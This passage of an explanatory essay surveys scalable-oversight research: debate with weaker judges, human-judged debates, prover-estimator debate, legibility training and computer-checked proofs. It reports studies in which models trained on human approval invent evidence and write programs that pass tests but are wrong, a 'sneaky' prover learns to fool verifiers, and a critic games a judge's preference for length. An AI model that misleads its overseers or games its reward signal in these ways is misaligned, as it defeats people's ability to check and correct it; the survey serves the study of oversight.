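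Newer models have had more success with problems the judge can see in full. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The last column below shows the change in the judge's score relative to consultancy. The score weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

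| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

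The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict the gain, since two of the coding pairs had nearly the same gap and only one benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

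The puzzle results are encouraging for an overseer who lacks a concept, because Gemini 3 Flash could verify an objection without being able to find the right rule. It could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it became much better at judging solutions when a critic gave it something specific to check, such as a grid that the proposed rule got wrong. However, a judge who has never found a rule may still understand it once someone points it out, so these puzzles don't show what would happen with a rule the judge couldn't grasp.

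Weak judges may also do better if the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 percent on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to verify agreed steps than to choose between sophisticated opposing arguments. But if both models make the same mistake, the judge gets no warning of it from their consensus.

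*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how the success of oversight depends on the gap in strength between overseer and model. It considers chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the usual formula gives the stronger side an expected score of 91 percent, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in three other games, including one about hidden flaws in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

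### Debate with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

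Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate figures match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. If 92 people did take part, the final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, and that range includes the 50 percent expected by chance. Debate seems to have corrected some people's mistakes, but it didn't make them reliable judges. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

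In one variation, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another aspect of the same topic. If they had learned how the topic worked from the debate, they should have done better on the new question. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the increase is not evidence that they had learned anything they could apply elsewhere, although Carro and colleagues describe it as a benefit that carries over.

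Even this experiment mostly tested missing facts, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever flown commercially. To test a missing concept, an experimenter could first confirm that the judges can't predict where it applies, then teach it to half of them. All the judges would then judge debates on questions whose answers depend on the concept. If the untaught judges did as well as the others, debate would have made up for the missing concept. AlphaZero's chess concepts would suit this test because a strong chess program can supply the correct answers.

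### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If debaters can narrow their disagreement, the judge may not need to follow most of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrote a large change to a piece of software. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by going through its calculation, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the software.

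This kind of debate, called recursive debate, fails if the honest debater can't find the step to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 92.9. So Alice splits her claim into seven smaller ones: that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 14, none from 15 to 27, and so on up to 80 to 92. The first six claims are true, but the last is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

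Her opponent, Bob, has to pick the false claim. With a number this small, he can try every division. But if the two primes each had hundreds of digits, he would have no known efficient way to find them. A quick test would still show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters would know that one of Alice's claims was false, but Bob could only guess which. If he guessed wrong, Alice would defend a true claim and win.

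Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. The problem can occur even with familiar ideas, such as what a factor is. It could be worse if the argument used concepts the judge lacked, because she might be unable to tell an honest debater who was stuck from a dishonest one who was inventing objections.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a new method, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives each of Alice's smaller claims a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a human judges the claim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she said and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

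In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the seven claims is false and give each a probability of 6/7. Suppose Alice can't find the flaw either, so she picks a claim at random and says his number is too low. Six times in seven the claim is true and she gains 1/7, and one time in seven it is false and she loses 6/7:

(6/7 × 1/7) − (1/7 × 6/7) = 0

On average she gains nothing, and Bob can maintain that the number isn't prime without finding a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier statement of the main theorem.)

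The method has a cost for honest arguments, because Bob can also cast doubt on those by giving many true claims slightly low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find an argument that is stable. If the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10. Bob can give each step a 90 percent chance and still insist that the conclusion is false, by saying that exactly one step is wrong. If Alice shows that one of the steps is certain, she corrects his number by only a tenth. Many mathematical proofs depend on every step in this way. If an honest Alice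 can't find a stable argument, the method rejects her conclusion even if it is true.

The theorem also assumes that humans judge the small questions in the last round correctly. That assumption could fail if the overseer lacks a concept the questions depend on. She can check a small claim about a library version, but if every step of an argument uses a concept she doesn't have, splitting the argument into smaller steps won't give her one she can judge.

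### Training a model to be checkable

Another approach is to train the model to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. They alternated between training the smaller model as a verifier and the larger one as a prover.

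The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised two roles, earning the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The next round's verifier trained on solutions of both kinds, so it learned to catch mistakes that had fooled earlier verifiers.

The prover became most accurate when the researchers rewarded it only for correct answers, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. Training it with the verifier kept the solutions legible but produced a smaller gain in accuracy. The researchers call this difference a legibility tax.

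As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. This suggests that a small verifier can substitute for a human reader to some extent, but the same training also produced a model that was better at fooling people. A solution counts as legible here if a reader would notice an error in it, even if it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

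*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by leaving the model that solves the problems unchanged and training another to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The solutions became more legible without losing accuracy, but the paper did not test this with people. Both experiments used arithmetic problems, which don't involve concepts that adults lack, so neither shows whether a model could learn to explain a solution that depends on an unfamiliar concept.

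### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Kirchner and colleagues could reward correctness because they had the correct answers. Companies often have only people's approval to reward, and a model can earn approval for an answer that merely looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model trains on such a signal. They trained one small model to answer questions about stories, using rewards from a model that had learned to predict human preferences. They trained another to write programs and rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

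People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes and the full text for each story question, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. In one version of the story task, people approved 41 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 65 percent of those from after it. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 59 percent, which is worse than guessing.

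The trained models invented evidence or picked out the parts of a story that supported a wrong answer. Their programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote and still be wrong. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The evaluators understood the subject and had all the information they needed, and lacked only time. An overseer who lacked a necessary concept would presumably be even easier to mislead.

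Debate may reduce this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model's approval as the reward. The weaker model, or judge, could solve about 66 percent of the problems. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent when a critic argued against each solution, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic recovered 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on correct answers. Without the critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's approval kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

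The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length. The researchers solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a point clearly. That could be a serious drawback if the point depends on a concept the judge has never encountered, since explaining the concept may well take more than 150 words.

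### Proofs checked by a computer

In mathematics, a judge can avoid being misled by having a computer check proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

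OpenAI provided some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. The number in the title is lower because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, when a sign error was found in a proof. It also revised fourteen others.

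A Lean proof gives every definition and step in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises. A confident tone doesn't affect the check, and one false step among a million makes it fail. This removes most of the difficulties with persuasive and obfuscated arguments, but only for claims that somebody can state formally, and nobody can yet state in Lean that a drug is safe enough to sell.

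Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem. A reader who didn't know this convention could think Lean had verified something false. The overseer therefore has to understand the concepts in the statement and the definitions behind them, but not those that appear only in the proof.

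A proof could explicitly define a concept that only the machine understands. For example, it might define a new quantity, prove three facts about it over 300 pages, and then derive a famous conjecture from those facts. Lean could confirm the proof even if nobody knew what the quantity measured or why anyone would think to define it. Mathematicians could then safely rely on the conjecture, but they might be unable to adapt the method to a similar problem.

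Checking a proof and understanding its ideas are separate stages of scientific work, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), which covers OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. The article reports that an independent group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, wants funding for researchers to understand the results and make them part of mathematics. The group hasn't endorsed the proofs. It maintains that human understanding is still necessary when machines produce the arguments.

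Understanding the results will probably take much longer than producing them. Each one took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning on average. CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) points out that even verifying the results may take far longer than generating them. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. It says it will pay for workshops on understanding the major results, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also plans to explain the mathematics better in future releases.

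It is too soon after the release to know how many of the ideas mathematicians can learn. The workshops could help answer that by including a test like the one the chess grandmasters took. Mathematicians could attempt a set of related problems, study one of the proofs, and then attempt a new set. If they solved more problems than colleagues who had spent the same time on an unrelated proof, they would have learned something usable from the proof, which Lean's verification alone can't show.
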